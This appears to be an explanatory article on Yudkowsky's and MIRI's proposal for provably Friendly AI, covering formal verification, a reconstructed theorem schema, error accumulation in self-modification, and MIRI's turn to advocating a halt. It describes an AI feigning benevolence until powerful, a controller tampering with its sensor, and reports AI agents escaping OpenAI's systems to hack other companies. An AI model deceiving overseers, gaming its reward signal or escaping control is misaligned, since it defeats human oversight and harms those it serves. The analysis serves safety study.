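# Provably Friendly AI: proving what a system is trying to do

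## What a proof about a program can say

Provably Friendly AI is a proposal to make advanced artificial intelligence safer by proving a mathematical theorem about how it chooses its actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed it in the 2000s, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he helped to found, developed it. The theorem would concern the AI's internal decision procedure and would not guarantee good outcomes in the world. It would show that, given its beliefs, the AI searches for actions that meet a specified criterion, and that it keeps this property when it changes itself.

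In April 2001, Yudkowsky announced the first draft of a long paper on Friendly AI in a mailing-list post, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). In the version he released that June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he applied the term to AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans, and meant by it that their actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He defined the term by outward behaviour and declined to tie it to any particular internal design. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from the same spring, also defined a Friendly AI by its actions. MIRI later described its aim as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable under self-improvement, which moves the definition from actions to goals. The debate over proof mostly uses this later sense, in which a Friendly AI, capitalised to mark the technical term, is an advanced AI whose goals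 are beneficial to humans.

### Formal verification

Programmers mostly look for mistakes by testing. They run the program on some inputs and compare the outputs with what they expected. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so nobody can try them all. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

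Formal verification is machine-checked proof that a program or design meets its specification, which is the exact statement the proof establishes. To write a specification, a developer has to write down what correctness means for the function at hand, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The proof also needs a model of the machine that defines what each instruction does, for instance that an assignment changes one variable and leaves the others alone. The proof starts from the program text and this model and reaches the specification in steps small enough for a checking program to confirm each one by rule.

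Finding such a chain of steps can be very hard, and no procedure finds one for every correct program. Checking one is mechanical, even when it is too long for people to check themselves. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, he supplied about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing checkable proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day. The checker is itself a program, and Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* documents a flaw in it. But the checker is small, and programmers have written independent versions to compare it with.

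### A routine that picks the highest score

Suppose a list holds n items, each with a score, and a routine has to return the position of an item with the highest score. Positions run from 0 to n − 1.

```
best := 0
k := 1
while k < n:
    if score[k] > score[best]:
        best := k
    k := k + 1
return best
```

The specification's precondition, which the caller must satisfy, is that the list contains at least one item. Its postcondition, which must hold when the routine finishes, is that `best` is a position in the list and that score[i] ≤ score[best] for every position i.

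The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that `best` is one of the first k positions and no score in those positions exceeds score[best]. At the start k is 1 and `best` is 0, so the invariant holds because the only score to compare is score[best] itself. Now suppose it holds at the top of some pass. If score[k] is higher than score[best], it is also higher than every earlier score, and the routine sets `best` to k. Otherwise `best` stays the same, and score[k] does not exceed score[best]. In both cases the invariant still holds after k goes up by one. Since n − k shrinks by one on each pass, k eventually reaches n and the loop ends. The first k positions are then the whole list, so the invariant is now the postcondition.

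This argument doesn't depend on the list's length or the scores in it, so it covers every non-empty list. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a sample program written in Dafny, uses essentially the same scan but returns the highest value instead of its position. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer wrote the conditions and the invariants, and the verifier does the rest of the proof automatically.

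A specification of this kind constrains the result but not the method. In *Find the maximal element in an array*, Filliâtre verified a routine that also returns a position but works inwards from both ends of the list. It repeatedly drops whichever end has the lower score, or the left one if they are equal, until one item remains. On the scores 3, 9, 4, 9, the scan above returns the second item and Filliâtre's routine returns the fourth. Both are correct because the postcondition does not specify which of the tied items to return.

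### Where the theorem stops

If a specification is too weak, a program that nobody would want can be proved to meet it. Dafny's guide for beginners gives the example of a routine meant to compute absolute values, where the programmer has specified only that the result is never negative. A routine that returns 0 for every input meets that specification. In the list example, if the specification required only a number at least as high as every score, and not that the number come from the list, a routine that returns the highest score plus one would meet it.

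Mistakes like this also occur in serious software. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security programs and verify them with an automatic prover, which proved all 49,280 of the required statements. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent had swapped two inputs in the formula that derives the encryption keys. The proofs still succeeded, as did the opening handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the error appeared only at the first encrypted packet. The proofs for that module ruled out crashes and stray memory accesses, but they didn't cover the order of the inputs because nobody had specified it.

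A true theorem can also fail to match what a program does when its model of the machine is inaccurate. The proof about the list treats scores as whole numbers of any size, but real machines usually have to fit numbers into 32 or 64 bits, as Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* notes. If an earlier calculation produces a score too large for that space, the stored number may wrap round to a negative one, and the routine will then pass over the item that should have been chosen.

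The clearest example of how much this matters in practice is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may touch). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code meets an abstract specification, assuming that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware are correct. The team later extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors, so the proof no longer assumes a correct compiler there. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including the correctness of some 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works to its specification. By the project's own account, seL4 has had no functional-correctness defect in its verified code in more than fifteen years of use since 2009. In the same period, its developers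 found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. This suggests that engineers can rely on a theorem where its assumptions hold.

Proving the theorem also took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to Kleppmann (2025) in *Prediction*. AI has since reduced the effort required. Donaldson dates the step change to the leading models of late 2025, and Philipp estimates that supervising AI agents took a twentieth to a fortieth of the time that verification by hand would have taken, though he bases the figure on a single comparison. Start-ups and large AI laboratories are now building systems to verify ordinary software, according to Metz in *Cyber Defence*, but someone must first specify how the software should behave. Donaldson points out that a checker will reject a faulty proof but cannot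 catch a mistake in the specification.

Suppose the specification of the list routine is right and the machine behaves as modelled. If the items are job applicants, the routine returns the top scorer whether the scores measure competence, CV length, or nothing at all. The same proof covers each case because the theorem defines "best" only as the highest score. Whoever assigned the scores must judge whether they measure anything worth having.

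### From a list to an agent

If the items on the list are possible actions and the scores come from a rule called expected utility, this routine is close to a program that acts. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers over the outcomes that might follow, each weighted by its probability: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o.

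A search is the part of a program that compares candidate actions by a score and picks one. The criterion is the formally specified standard behind the score, and the usual example is a utility function. The probabilities of each action's results come from the AI's world-model, the learned representation of its surroundings that it uses to make predictions. Writers on this subject use "beliefs" to mean the contents of the world-model.

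A dispatch program, for example, might choose a route for an ambulance using a utility function that assigns 1 if the ambulance reaches the patient within ten minutes and 0 otherwise. According to its world-model, the chance of arriving in time is 0.9 over the bridge and 0.7 by the ring road. Those are also the expected utilities, so the search picks the bridge. But the bridge closed an hour ago and the world-model does not yet include the closure, so the ambulance arrives late.

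A theorem that the search always selects the action with the highest expected utility, given the world-model, is still true after this episode. It is an internal guarantee, a proved statement about the computations inside an AI. An external guarantee is a proved statement about what happens in the world, or in a formal model of the world, when the AI acts. For the dispatch program, an external guarantee might be that the ambulance arrives within ten minutes on at least nine calls in ten. Proving that would require a formal model of roads, traffic and closures as well as of the computer, and the result would hold in the real city only as far as the model fits it. The seL4 developers say of their own work that some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world always remains, and that people have to validate those assumptions by means other than proof.

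An internal guarantee needs far fewer such assumptions, since the only physical thing it has to model is the computer, but much less follows from it. The dispatch program could satisfy its theorem with an outdated map or a badly chosen utility function, such as one that assigns 1 whenever the ambulance reaches any address within ten minutes.

The word "provably" tends to blur this difference. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* compares the case with cryptography, where Michael Rabin showed in 1979 that decrypting his system's messages without the key would be as hard as factoring a very large number. Ronald Rivest soon pointed out that the task would be much easier for an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. The theorem was sound, but its formal model of an attacker didn't include this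 ability. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people often took it for a promise of complete safety. MIRI thought Yudkowsky probably had in mind proofs about an AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world.

Yudkowsky was attracted to proof because he expected advanced AI to rewrite itself. In 2001 he already assumed that such systems might improve themselves far beyond the human level, and he ruled out safety measures that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. An AI that rewrites itself thousands of times could introduce an error into its own goals each time, and the programmers cannot inspect every new version. In a 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, provided the axioms are consistent. He hoped that an AI able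 to reason as well as a human mathematician could prove each rewrite correct before making it.

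## The case for proving what an AI is trying to do

In March 2010 Yudkowsky stated the theorem he had in mind in one sentence, in a comment on a blog post. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, then his colleague at the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name until 2013), had discussed provably Friendly AI in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), and Yudkowsky thought Goertzel was arguing against something of a straw man. He replied that nobody was offering a proof that the physical universe would turn out well. The proofs would cover only events inside the CPU, the chip that executes the program, and so only the AI's own thinking. Researchers would try to prove that "this AI will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs", and that it preserves this whole property, "including this clause", as it modifies itself.

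The goal function is the criterion and the beliefs are the world-model, so the quoted sentence is an internal guarantee like the one for the ambulance-dispatch program. The rest is the preservation clause. The words "including this clause" require every successor to have the entire property, including the requirement to pass it on, so the guarantee extends to every later version. Without those words, the theorem would guarantee only that the AI maximises the goal function and will replace itself only with a program that does the same. The replacement would have the right goal, but the theorem would allow it to build a third program with a different one.

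Goertzel rewrote his post to include the comment. He called the idea "internally Friendly" AI, as distinct from "physically Friendly" AI, and doubted that anyone could work out how the two were connected. Yudkowsky had already taken the same position in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his views written in December 2008 during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In it, he applied the guarantee to the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, not to external consequences, and wanted it to hold through a billion successive self-modifications. He deliberately left out his justifications but gave them in other papers.

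### Why the aim and not the behaviour

Engineers usually make a machine safe by anticipating what could happen to it. The designers of a nuclear reactor consider events such as valves failing and cores overheating, and design the reactor so that such events don't cause a catastrophe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives a toaster as a simpler example. Its designer intended it for bread, but nothing inside the toaster represents that purpose, so it may start a fire if someone puts cloth in it.

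IBM's engineers could not have built Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by choosing a move in advance for every possible position. There are far too many positions, and a machine limited to moves the engineers thought good would have played only as well as they did, and they were not world champions. To build a machine that played better than they did, they had to give up predicting its moves.

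Deep Blue's programmers could still be confident that its moves would tend to steer the game towards positions that count as wins under the rules of chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider this confidence justified, although the programmers could not have foreseen how the machine would answer a particular attack on its king. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, makes the same point with an everyday example. When a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive.

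An AI that works in many domains will meet situations that nobody has faced before. Its designers cannot list the right behaviour for each one, so they can only put a condition on consequences, for example that the AI should choose actions that do not harm humans. This condition works only if the system predicts the consequences of its own actions. Verifying such a system therefore requires finding out which consequences its search favours or, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky put it, "what the system is trying to do". They admit that the resulting guarantee sounds odd, like an engineer giving an assurance that an airplane's design is very safe while having no idea how it will fly. But they find it hard to see what other guarantee a general intelligence could come with.

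*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) adds a reason not to rely on observed behaviour. An AI with harmful goals might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, because it could not achieve those goals if people destroyed it first. Such an AI could pass the same tests as a safe one, but inspecting its search might tell them apart. The paper notes that inspecting Deep Blue could not have shown that it would beat Kasparov, but might have shown that it looked for winning positions and not losing ones. Deep Blue was searching for wins both in 1996, when it lost to Kasparov, and in 1997, when it won the rematch.

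The task is harder than the comparison with chess suggests. The rules of chess define a win exactly, and a program can store the position without error, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm to humans. The argument also gives only limited support to proof. If it is right, safety has to depend on the AI's aims, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky credit Deep Blue's programmers with justified confidence without mentioning any proof. The reason for wanting a proof is that an AI may modify itself.

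### A million changes in a row

An AI that has a goal normally has a reason to keep it. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he would likely refuse it. They expect most utility functions to be stable for the same reason, if the AI can correctly predict the results of modifying itself. They warn that an AI could predict wrongly and damage its goals by mistake.

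Mistakes about goals are harder to correct than mistakes about the world. If the dispatch program sends an ambulance to a closed bridge, it can use the late arrival to correct its map. But if a faulty rewrite leaves it with a utility function that rewards reaching any address at all, a wrong address will score as a success, and nothing will prompt the program to correct the error. Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly argue that an AI whose tactic fails can update its model of the world and try again, but an AI that rewrites itself may have to make a million changes in a row without a catastrophic one.

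Small error rates add up quickly under these conditions. Suppose each change independently has a probability p of damaging the AI's goals, and no later change repairs the damage. The goals then survive n changes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For example, if p is one in a million, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a million changes. The table gives the chance of survival for other cases, including the billion changes that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2008.

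| Number of changes | One error per million changes | One error per hundred million changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 1 million | 37% | 99% |
| 1 billion | practically zero | 0.005% |

Yudkowsky's answer was that the AI should prove each change safe before making it. In the 2005 comment that MIRI reproduces, he argued that the steps of a long proof are not independent sources of failure, because if the axioms are sound and the checker works, every step is right, however many there are. He did not claim that proofs are certain.

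Suppose there is a 1% chance that something all the proofs rely on is wrong, such as the axioms, the checker or the specification. If nothing else can go wrong, the AI's goals have at least a 99% chance of surviving, whether there are ten changes or a billion. All the remaining risk comes from a few shared assumptions, which people can examine before they switch the AI on.

Some risks still grow with the number of changes. A hardware fault can occur independently at each change, so Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a computer chip as only "almost perfectly deterministic". An AI that has to trust its successors' proofs also faces a logical difficulty called the Löbian obstacle. But engineers can reduce hardware faults with redundant components, and proof still removes a kind of error that would otherwise accumulate.

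Yudkowsky modeled the process on chip design. Manufacturers cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers verify the design by machine-checked proof. In 2006 no program could find such a proof by itself, because the number of possible next steps grew exponentially. An engineer therefore chose the intermediate results, a complex program filled in the steps between them, and a simple program checked every step. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might be able to do the engineer's part too and apply the method to its own code. This was speculative at the time, but the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 came with about 17 million lines of machine-checked code, so finding long proofs is no longer the most doubtful part of the plan. The AI would still need an exact statement to prove.

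### The phrase "provably Friendly"

The origin of the phrase is not entirely clear. In 2010, Goertzel put "(mathematically) provably Friendly AI" in quotation marks and wrote that Yudkowsky had often said it would be desirable. In 2013, MIRI explained why its staff tried to avoid the phrase. It said that people often accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AI, but that it could find no example of him using those words.

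A reader then pointed out several passages, which MIRI added to its post in October 2014. In October 2008 Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what he meant, and in a comment that month he wrote of a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". That December he described a mind that would make only "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", which he called the only way he could see to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI. Goertzel's wording was therefore close to Yudkowsky's. But in two of the three passages the proof concerns the AI's changes to itself rather than whether its effects are good, which agrees with the 2010 comment.

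MIRI said that a Friendly AI might work if researchers prove it correct and "definitely won't work" if they don't. So MIRI did not think a proof would be sufficient. The formal specification might leave out something people care about, and the reasoning might contain an unnoticed error. MIRI expected friendliness to be much harder to specify than security or ordinary safety, because specifying it involves a good deal of philosophy and humans are, in its view, notoriously bad at philosophy.

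### Is a proof necessary?

The arguments above do not establish MIRI's much stronger claim that an unproved AI would definitely fail. The calculation shows that an AI's chances of survival fall as it makes more unproved changes. A 37% chance is poor, but it isn't certain failure. Failure becomes practically certain at a billion changes if the error rate stays at one in a million.

An AI may not have to make nearly that many changes without proof. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expects that, by default, researchers with only a shallow understanding will build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift. He expects it to become intelligent enough later to guarantee its own improvements, after which its values will stay fixed. If an AI with bad goals can reach this stage, an AI with good goals presumably can too. If it gets there after a thousand unproved changes,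 each with a one-in-a-million chance of error, its original goals would have a 99.9% chance of surviving.

Defending the necessity claim would require showing that the haphazard period is long or that errors in it are common. Yudkowsky probably expected them to be common, since he thought the builders of such an AI would not understand what they were building. That worry is reasonable, but it is about whether the builders understand their system. A proof would be strong evidence that they do, though it may not be the only possible evidence.

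The calculation also assumes that nothing catches an error after it happens. An AI could keep its previous version running and have it examine each change. If this check caught 99% of errors, the effective error rate would fall from one in a million to one in a hundred million, and the chance of surviving a million changes would rise from 37% to 99%. A defender of proof could reply that a less capable version will miss more errors as its successors become harder for it to understand, and that an error that escapes one check may well escape all of them. This objection seems serious if capability grows very quickly, but less so if it grows slowly. The percentages depend on assumed error rates, and nobody knows the true rates.

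Yudkowsky and MIRI were not consistent about whether proof is necessary. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky called proof only "one way" in which an AI might remain knowably stable in its goals. He answered people who thought Friendly AI impossible by pointing out that humans are minds too, and that some of them are nice. Nobody has proved anything about those humans, but they also cannot rewrite their own brains, so they are a poor guide to self-modifying AI. MIRI predicts certain failure without proofs, but in the same post it describes them as a useful complement to testing that gives people more confidence than they could otherwise have. It adds that a proof about an AI's top layer of control might be enough, without verifying the entire system.

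Goertzel proposed an alternative that did not require proof. His AI would have a beneficial goal and a second objective of keeping it simple to estimate how well the AI would achieve that goal. It would then tend to avoid changes with effects that are hard to foresee. He offered only the idea, with no design or results, and the AI's builders would have to decide how much weight to give each objective. The proposal is too sketchy to refute the necessity claim, but it describes another way an AI might limit risky changes to itself.

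A weaker claim is easier to defend. An AI that will modify itself a very large number of times needs a way to check the changes without letting errors accumulate, and machine-checked proof is the best-understood candidate. The "definitely" claim is stronger than anything Yudkowsky or MIRI argued for in these papers.

### From proof to a halt

MIRI no longer expects technical research to succeed in time. It worked mainly on the mathematical foundations of the problem from 2013 and added more engineering-heavy projects in 2017. By December 2020, Nate Soares, now its president, had concluded that the work begun in 2017 had largely failed.

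In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would now put policy and public communication ahead of research, and would press for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He thought alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In the *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI said it was more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments.

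Yudkowsky and Soares went further. According to a footnote in Bourgon's update, both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They would rather see people enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and leave alignment to those smarter minds. This is a big change for Yudkowsky, who had proposed to solve the problem with a theorem. One MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing in another footnote that research was still the organisation's greater strength in the medium to long term.

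Later statements are at least as pessimistic. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. MIRI's fundraising appeal that December mentioned only a small amount of in-house technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). On its website, MIRI admits that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and calls for a complete stop to AI development until someone solves the alignment problem.

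The events of 2026 have not changed their minds. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) looked back in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* on a summer when AI agents got out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies. In October, IBTimes UK reported in *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* that Soares wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and let researchers work on specialised systems, such as those for cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

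Bourgon argues for a halt on the grounds that there is too little time, not that alignment is impossible. He wants the halt to last until humanity's knowledge, and its "justified confidence" in its understanding of these systems, have drastically changed. A theorem about an AI's aims might help provide that confidence, but he does not require one for the halt to end.

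## What the theorem would have to state

To turn Yudkowsky's 2010 sentence into a theorem, someone would have to define "goal function", "beliefs" and "self-modifies", which are undefined in the comment Goertzel quotes in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI*. Yudkowsky (2005) had already given the general form in a mailing-list message, *Technical definitions of FAI*, which defined Friendliness, for technical purposes, as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". This invariant has to hold after each rewrite of the program, whereas the one in the proof about the list routine only had to hold after each pass through a loop.

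The schema below reconstructs the theorem from these two statements. Yudkowsky did not write it in this form. It has nine blanks for a designer to fill.

### The schema

Let h be the AI's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. A learner turns h into probabilities M_h(w) over possible world-models w. Feature identification, written F, is the step that finds inside a world-model the things the criterion refers to, so F(w, a) is what w predicts about those things if the AI takes action a. The utility function U gives that prediction a score, and the value of an action is its expected utility:

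V(a, h) = Σ M_h(w) · U(F(w, a)), where the sum runs over the world-models w.

A program P has the property if it meets two conditions:

1. For every history h in a stated class H, V(P(h), h) ≥ max V(a, h) − ε, where P(h) is the action P takes and the maximum runs over the available actions a.
2. Every successor of P has this whole property, for the same U and including this condition.

The inequality requires the program's action to score within a small allowance, ε, of the best available action. Like the specification of the list routine, it constrains the result but not the method, so whether meeting it amounts to "trying" is a separate question. The other condition, the preservation clause, refers to itself, but the circularity is harmless because P meets the clause if all its successors satisfy the inequality, all their successors do, and so on without end.

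Suppose a program controls a town's water supply. Its world-models differ only on whether the main pipe is sound (probability 0.95) or cracked (probability 0.05). Releasing water scores 10 if the pipe is sound and −100 if it is cracked, because the street would flood. Holding the water back scores 2 either way. Then V(release) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5 and V(hold) = 2, so the program releases the water. The theorem is still true if the pipe turns out to be cracked and the street floods.

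Some of what the theorem would have to state has already been formalized. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) defines probability distributions over outcomes and their expected utility in Lean, and gives a machine-checked proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. According to that theorem, anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms ranks the gambles as if by expected utility.

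An earlier paper, Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), also proposed that an agent infer a model of its environment from its history and then compute utility from that model, not directly from its observations. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable model, whereas the schema keeps all of them. If "sound" and "cracked" are separate models and "sound" is likelier, Hibbard's agent ignores the possibility of a crack and values releasing at 10. His models can include chance, so a designer could avoid this by making the pipe's state an uncertain variable within a single model.

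### Histories and beliefs

The class H determines when the guarantee applies. If H contains only histories in which every gauge works, the theorem does not cover histories in which a gauge fails. If the conditions on H contradict each other, H is empty and the theorem is true of every program, but a proof checker will still accept it.

A designer might therefore prefer to include every possible history. The inequality can hold for all of them, because a search can pick the highest V on any input. But no learner can stay accurate on every history, since somebody could feed it false readings for years.

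The words "given its beliefs" do not require the beliefs to be accurate. A learner that always gave a probability of 0.5 that the pipe is sound, whatever the gauges read, would make V(release) equal to −45, and the controller would hold water back forever while still satisfying the theorem. The theorem could rule this out without mentioning the world by requiring that the beliefs follow from a stated prior (the probabilities the AI starts with) under Bayes' rule.

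A proof that a system maximizes expected reward can guarantee little about what it will do. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers can prove theorems about it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any computable policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each history, there is a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects the policy to earn a reward above some small threshold.

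The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An agent that always obeys sees no evidence against this belief, so the weight never falls. If the threshold is 1% of the maximum reward, about 99% of the weight stays on that environment. A water controller with such a prior about releasing water would hold it every day, and holding would maximize its expected utility each time.

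Leike and Hutter's "indifference" prior applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime. Under this prior, nothing the agent observes during its lifetime depends on what it does. Every policy is therefore optimal, so a theorem stating that a program maximises expected utility would hold for any program.

To exclude such priors, the theorem would need a standard that compares M_h with the world, so it would no longer be a purely internal guarantee. Most results of this kind assume realizability, meaning that the prior gives some probability to the true environment. Demski and Garrabrant, two MIRI researchers, object in their survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment and cannot hold an exact model of it.

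Without realizability, a Bayesian learner still predicts its observations almost as well as the best model it has. Its total error, on a logarithmic scale, exceeds that of any model by at most ln(1/p), where p is the model's prior probability. For the "cracked" model, with p = 0.05, this bound is about 3. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the learner's probabilities may oscillate forever and that its estimates of hidden variables may be bad. The state of the pipe is a hidden variable. If the fault is a sticking valve, which none of the controller's models includes, the controller might alternate between "sound" and "cracked" indefinitely.

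Exploration helps with bad priors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one model at random according to its probabilities and acts as if that model were true. The water controller would then release 95% of the time and hold 5% of the time. Holding lowers V by 2.5 points, so it violates the inequality unless ε is at least 2.5. A designer who wants the agent to have accurate beliefs about untried actions may have to accept a weaker guarantee about its choices.

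### What the utility function scores

When a designer writes U, the agent has not yet learned its world-model, so U cannot refer directly to anything in it. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, which could be a description or a set of images, and having the agent search the model for a match. Hibbard acknowledges that nothing may match, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. The theorem could hold even then, because if F returns "not found" and U scores this as 0, every action scores 0 and any choice satisfies the inequality.

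A match with the wrong thing is more dangerous. Suppose F is computed from the flow sensor instead of the water, and the controller can make the sensor show a perfect supply. Tampering scores 12 whether the pipe is sound or cracked, while releasing and holding score at most 10. The controller therefore tampers and the town gets no water, even though the theorem holds. If F had been computed from the water, tampering would have scored no better than holding. Yudkowsky described a similar case in 2005, in which an AI that maximises a reward channel redefines the channel as an internal counter, and remarked that "you would have proved something unhelpful".

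The utility function has to be fixed before anyone looks at the program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility when the agent's latest action is the one the policy prescribes and zero otherwise. A theorem stating only that a program maximises some utility function would therefore be true of any program, even a controller that opens its valve whenever a loose relay clicks.

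### Actions the program does not take

The inequality compares the chosen action with the other available ones. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, "But what are the available actions?" A deterministic program in a given situation will do exactly one thing. If the list contains only that action, it is trivially the best. Suppose the water controller could also call an engineer, with a value of 7, but the list omits this option. The theorem still holds when the controller releases water, with a value of 4.5.

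The list can also omit physical effects of the program's outputs. Soares and Fallenstein describe an evolutionary algorithm, meant to produce an oscillating circuit, that instead used the tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. Similarly, a controller whose only commands are "release" and "hold" might shake its sensor loose by alternating them quickly.

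Even with a complete list, the designer has to specify how the program works out what would happen if it took an action that it does not take. Evidential decision theory, one of two standard ways to do this, treats the action as evidence and updates on it. Suppose the plant's records show that staff released water only after an inspector had approved the pipe. A controller that updates on its own release might then raise the probability that the pipe is sound to 0.99 and the value of releasing to 8.9, even though releasing water doesn't repair the pipe.

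Causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention that does not change the state of the pipe, so the value stays at 4.5. The schema is causal in this respect, because M_h(w) does not depend on a. An evidential version would use M_h(w | a).

Causal reasoning can also go wrong when other parts of the world run the same program. Suppose two plants use identical controllers and share a pipe that can carry the flow from one plant but not both. Each controller treats the other's choice as fixed. If each expects the other to hold, both conclude that releasing is safe, so both release and the pipe bursts. Soares and Fallenstein make this point with two identical programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each reasons that it does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each instead of the 2 each they would have got by cooperating.

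If the controller can predict itself and is certain that it will hold, it gives releasing a probability of zero, so probabilities conditional on releasing are undefined. Adding a little uncertainty does not solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best action only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. When the agent considers that action, it concludes that its circuits must be damaged, so the action looks bad.

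An agent that chooses by searching for proofs can make a bad choice because of what it proves. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

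If the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0" were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true. So would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can work this out, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So an agent that follows its decision rule perfectly and searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

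Demski and Garrabrant use this to show that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of what would happen if an agent acted differently, not to predict what real machines will do. A water controller that does not appear in its own world-model can avoid the problem, because its designer can run the model once for each command and compare the results. The problem is harder for a self-modifying AI because it has to reason about its own code.

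### How close to the best, and how soon

With ε = 3, the water controller could hold and still satisfy the theorem, because 2 is more than 4.5 − 3. Holding is safe, but a flood scores 110 points lower than a successful release, so the same ε would also permit a way of releasing water that raised the chance of a flood by 2.7 percentage points. ε means nothing until the designer fixes the scale of U. If every score were multiplied by ten, the controller would rank its options exactly as before, but the gap between releasing and holding would be 25, and an ε of 3 would no longer permit holding.

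Small allowances can also grow. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that can modify themselves and that discount the future, so that each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the most an agent can hope for is 1/(1 − γ). If its choices may fall short of the best by ε, its worst-case loss by step t is:

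min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

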